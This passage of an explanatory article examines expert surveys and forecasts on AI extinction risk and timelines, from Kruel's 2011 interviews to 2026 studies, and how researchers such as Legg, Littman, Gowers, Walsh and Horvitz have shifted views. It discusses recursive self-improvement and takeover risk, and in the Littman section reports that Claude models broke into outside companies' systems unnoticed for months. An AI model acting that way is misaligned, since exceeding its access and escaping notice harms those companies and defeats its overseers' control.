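| Richard Carrier, historian | 2020, 2040, 2080 | Near zero with the technology of the time | 33% or more, with funding | About 10<sup>−20</sup> or less, against people's will |

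Legg's figure is for extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and he said he did not think anybody had a good estimate. Carrier's figure is far too confident. Someone who made a billion judgements every second, each with that chance of being wrong, would average one mistake about every 3,000 years. Carrier also thought it at least 90% likely that people would eventually choose to replace themselves with something better, which he counted separately.

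The researchers' reasons are more useful than their numerical estimates. Hayes argued that a machine that learns remains the same machine, better informed but no more intelligent. Littman doubted that introspection could "turbocharge" intelligence, because the only way to find out what works is to try it in the world. Hayes's objection doesn't apply to an AI that designs and tests new training methods, since its successor can be a different and better learner. Littman's objection still has some force because experiments take time, as reflected in his higher estimate for five years than for a few days.

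Schmidhuber, by contrast, thought some of his own group's work was "almost there". In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* he cites his Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the change would be useful. He also thought that attempts to make all AIs friendly "seem doomed", because once someone published a practical recipe, users would give their AIs many conflicting goals. Legg expected the human developers of a human-level AI to make it superhuman first, after which it would probably start to improve itself. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

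Two of the people working towards general AI took rapid self-improvement more seriously than Littman, Finin or Hayes did. Kruel's interviews cannot show whether they understood the subject better or overestimated their own field.

### Why 37 interviews cannot measure a field

Kruel chose his interviewees informally. When a LessWrong reader wrote that the work of Legg and Demski frightened him, Kruel asked who else he was afraid of, so that he could contact them. AI Impacts classified 27 of the respondents as 10 AGI researchers, 13 researchers in other parts of AI, one futurist and three people in none of these groups. AGI was then a small specialism, so its researchers were heavily overrepresented. One reader of the Schmidhuber interview, who had noticed that AGI researchers in another survey gave early dates, suggested this might be because they expect their own method to work within their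 careers and assume that if it fails, nobody else's will work either.

A bigger problem is that most of the experts Kruel contacted had not replied when he published Schmidhuber's answers, and some who had replied asked him not to publish what they wrote. One expert called speculation about AI a waste of time, and another could not take part because of an employer's policy.

Suppose that one researcher in five is worried about extinction, and that 40% of the worried ones reply but only 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 researchers, 80 worried and 80 unworried people would reply, so a mostly unworried field would look evenly divided. The bias could also run the other way, if people who think the idea ridiculous enjoy saying so. Even without bias, 20 answers are too few to estimate the field's median precisely. In a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from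 about the sixth-lowest answer to the fifteenth-lowest.

Kruel also revised the questions twice after asking LessWrong readers for suggestions. He asked early respondents when they expected "human-level machine intelligence", a phrase that Hayes rejected as meaningless and Legg called vague. The question they received about extinction had no time limit.

This matters much more to readers who want reassurance from the numbers than to those who want to know the experts' reasons. IIIM's *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from an Icelandic AI institute, presents two of the interviews as having "helped dispel some concerns and misconceptions". Two researchers' explanations of why they are not worried don't show that their colleagues agree.

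### Larger surveys and their wording

AI Impacts later ran much larger surveys of its own. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the autumn 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those invited responded, or 2,778 people. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, that date was 2060.

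When Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for a 50% chance was 69 years later, in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer. If the wording can change an answer this much, a ten-year difference between two surveys may mean very little.

The extinction questions have a similar problem. Different groups of respondents answered three versions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

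| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. Kruel warned about this mistake when he said that a detailed story is less probable than any of its parts. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, so it would be misleading to say the field expects extinction or dismisses it.

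In March 2025 a panel of the AAAI, the association that Dietterich and Horvitz had both led, published a survey with 475 respondents. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which supports Walsh's view that AGI would need new ideas as well as more computing power. Around 70% opposed halting AGI research until people had a way to control such systems fully. This is weak evidence about how dangerous they thought AGI would be, because someone can oppose a halt and still think the risk is serious.

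The most recent large study of risk has the most alarming figures, but also the broadest definition of catastrophe. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community, collected by researchers from the university and MIT. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. Of 24 kinds of risk, they thought 18 were each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results in the next five years if nobody does anything more to reduce them. With practical precautions, the number fell to five.

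"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify, even though it wouldn't threaten extinction. The overall chance of a catastrophe is also unclear, because it depends on how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. If they all depended on the same failure, it could be as low as 10%. Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, cautiously described it as "at least a 10 per cent chance". The experts' top priorities included cyberattacks, weapons development and competition between developers, so the study gives more support to people who worry about serious harm within a few years than to either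 side of the argument about superintelligence.

Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields who were due to attend a summit on existential security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, five times the median AI researchers gave in 2023 for a 100-year period. Most of the summit group had chosen their work because they thought the danger was real. They have probably read more of the arguments than the average conference author, but they are also the least likely to have rejected them.

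### How well experts forecast AI

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. Five months later, the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027. The difference between the milestones is too small to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

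The recent record suggests that the slower forecasts deserve less trust. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected more progress than most people, yet his own error was bigger. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and they had reached 94% by September.

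We should therefore move the panel's dates earlier, but we can't tell from Todd's results by how much. They cover only a year and a half, and revenue and test scores are only rough guides to when a machine will outperform professionals at everything. Company leaders' dates should move later. Walsh noted in July 2025 that Elon Musk had predicted AGI by 2026 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said 2026 or 2027. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents, working without help, still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them.

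Among Kruel's respondents, Legg's dates have held up best so far. By late 2026 AI systems had settled well-known problems in mathematics and computer science, so one could reasonably argue that they were already "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" in some of the fields Kruel named. Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Littman gave a 10% chance by 2050, and so less than 10% by 2028. If it arrives by 2028, that would favour Legg's forecast over Littman's by more than five to one. But when 20 people give dates, one of them is likely to be close, and nobody in 2011 could have known which. Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI", with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language, by about the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which one reader suggested as a candidate, appeared in 2022.

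Littman also made a prediction as a joke, and it failed in an instructive way. He had once plotted the speed of the best algorithms for 3-SAT, which took time *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for ever smaller values of *c*, and found that the line fell to 1 in 2050. He did not take the graph seriously. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 grow more slowly than *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for every *c* above 1, so in that sense the line reached 1 about 24 years early. (This does not prove P = NP, as Littman's joke supposed, because an algorithm can be faster than every exponential and still be slower than every polynomial.)

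Littman could be wrong by decades about when human-level AI will arrive and still be right that it won't kill everyone, because Kruel asked him to assume that such AI existed when judging the risk. An error in timing matters more for anyone who, like Brookings, was calm because they expected to have plenty of time.

### Who has moved

Legg has barely changed his forecast. In Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, the same year he had given Kruel for human-level AI. He expected full AGI within a decade, so the human-level AI he forecast earlier may have been a harder target than minimal AGI. Despite his concern about AGI, he worked to build it at DeepMind, where TIME reports that he often talked to job applicants about how soon it could arrive and about its risks.

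Littman is still largely unworried. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he expected people to build AGI eventually, but thought it was very far off and saw little value in working on its long-term risks. By September 2025, timing no longer seemed to be his main reason. According to Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), he said on a podcast, "We're the people, we're in charge here. Programs are not in charge, they're programs." People do have authority over programs, but Anthropic's staff also had authority over the Claude models that broke into outside companies' systems, and they took months to find out about one of the break-ins.

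#### Gowers and other mathematicians

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, also took part in Kruel's series. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Gowers wrote in October 2026 that until recently his arguments had been "layer-1" ones, meaning objections that occur to people when they first think about the subject and that have long had standard replies. Those replies have replies too, and he thinks a critic should know them.

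Hayes had made much the same argument to Kruel, comparing a superintelligent machine to an unworldly scholar who has no desires and simply answers questions. The standard reply is instrumental convergence, which applies to any machine that pursues a goal, whether or not it has feelings or ill will. Companies have also since built agents that carry out plans, so the scholar is a poor model of current systems.

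Gowers agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Tsimerman founded, because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had always worried more about climate change, and he admits that he had avoided reading about extinction partly because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He asks whether, if he came to believe that there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. When he eventually read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he finished it within 24 hours and thought it better than he had expected, but he still calls himself "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position.

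Gowers's experience is weak evidence that the danger is real, since a clever person can find a wrong argument hard to answer. It is better evidence of a problem with surveys, because in 2024 he could have given a confident answer without having looked closely at the arguments, and no survey of researchers can show how many of its respondents are in the same position.

Other mathematicians were more certain. Green (2026) reports in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that 42 mathematicians, all Fellows of Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to the society's president in September 2026 that people should be very worried about the speed of AI development. Green argues that mathematicians can see this "independently, and very clearly", without relying on the companies' publicity. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter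 but could not sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

Mathematicians are well placed to judge how fast AI is improving at mathematics, so their judgment counters the suspicion that the progress is hype. But they have no special knowledge of what goals an AI will have or whether people could stop it. A letter has the same weakness as Kruel's interviews, because it shows how many people signed but not how many declined.

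#### Walsh, Horvitz and the others

Walsh has changed his mind less than it appears. His 2016 forecast of 30 or 40 years implied a date between 2046 and 2056. In July 2025 he thought it reasonable to suppose that AI would match and probably exceed human intelligence "in the lifetime of our children", and that AGI might even arrive "in our own lifetime". These forecasts are compatible, but his tone had changed. He wrote that the speed and scale of change had surprised him most, and that Andrew Ng no longer had a point in comparing worry about evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, as Ng had done in 2015. Walsh was still not very worried about AGI itself, because he thought the danger lay in power and not in intelligence.

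In February 2026 Walsh told Australia's National Press Club that the country was "dangerously unprepared" for AI and needed new laws. According to UNSW's *'Dangerously unprepared'* (2026), he listed present harms, including scam advertisements, dangerous medical advice from AI doctors, software that makes fake nude images of women, and AI companies' use of books, including his own, without consent or payment. He also wanted Australia to invest much more in AI, and pointed out that Singapore had invested fifteen times as much with less than a quarter of the population. In 2016 he had called for planning for AI's effects on work and war, so the speech continues his earlier position and does not show that he now fears extinction.

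Horvitz has moved further. In Horvitz (2024), *A Moment in Time for AI*, he described himself as "cautious and concerned" about how people might use AI. He listed risks to biosecurity, privacy, fairness and the reliability of information, among others, but did not discuss extinction. He wrote that much of the detailed operation of generative models "remains a mystery", unlike the systems based on probability theory that he had helped to develop. When he saw how an early version of GPT-4 behaved in August 2022, he thought it important to get permission to show it to experts in other fields.

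Two years later Horvitz, one of the critics with the highest standing in the field, co-wrote a paper with Chan and colleagues urging preparation for the kind of intelligence explosion that he and Dietterich had doubted in 2015. He had always wanted people to study the possibility, so the change is in how seriously he takes it. A co-author need not agree with every sentence of a joint paper, but this warning is much stronger than the one he helped to write in 2015.

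His change of emphasis does not show what Dietterich now thinks. Agar's 2016 article and Kruel's post from about 2012 also record what they argued then, and may not reflect their current opinions.
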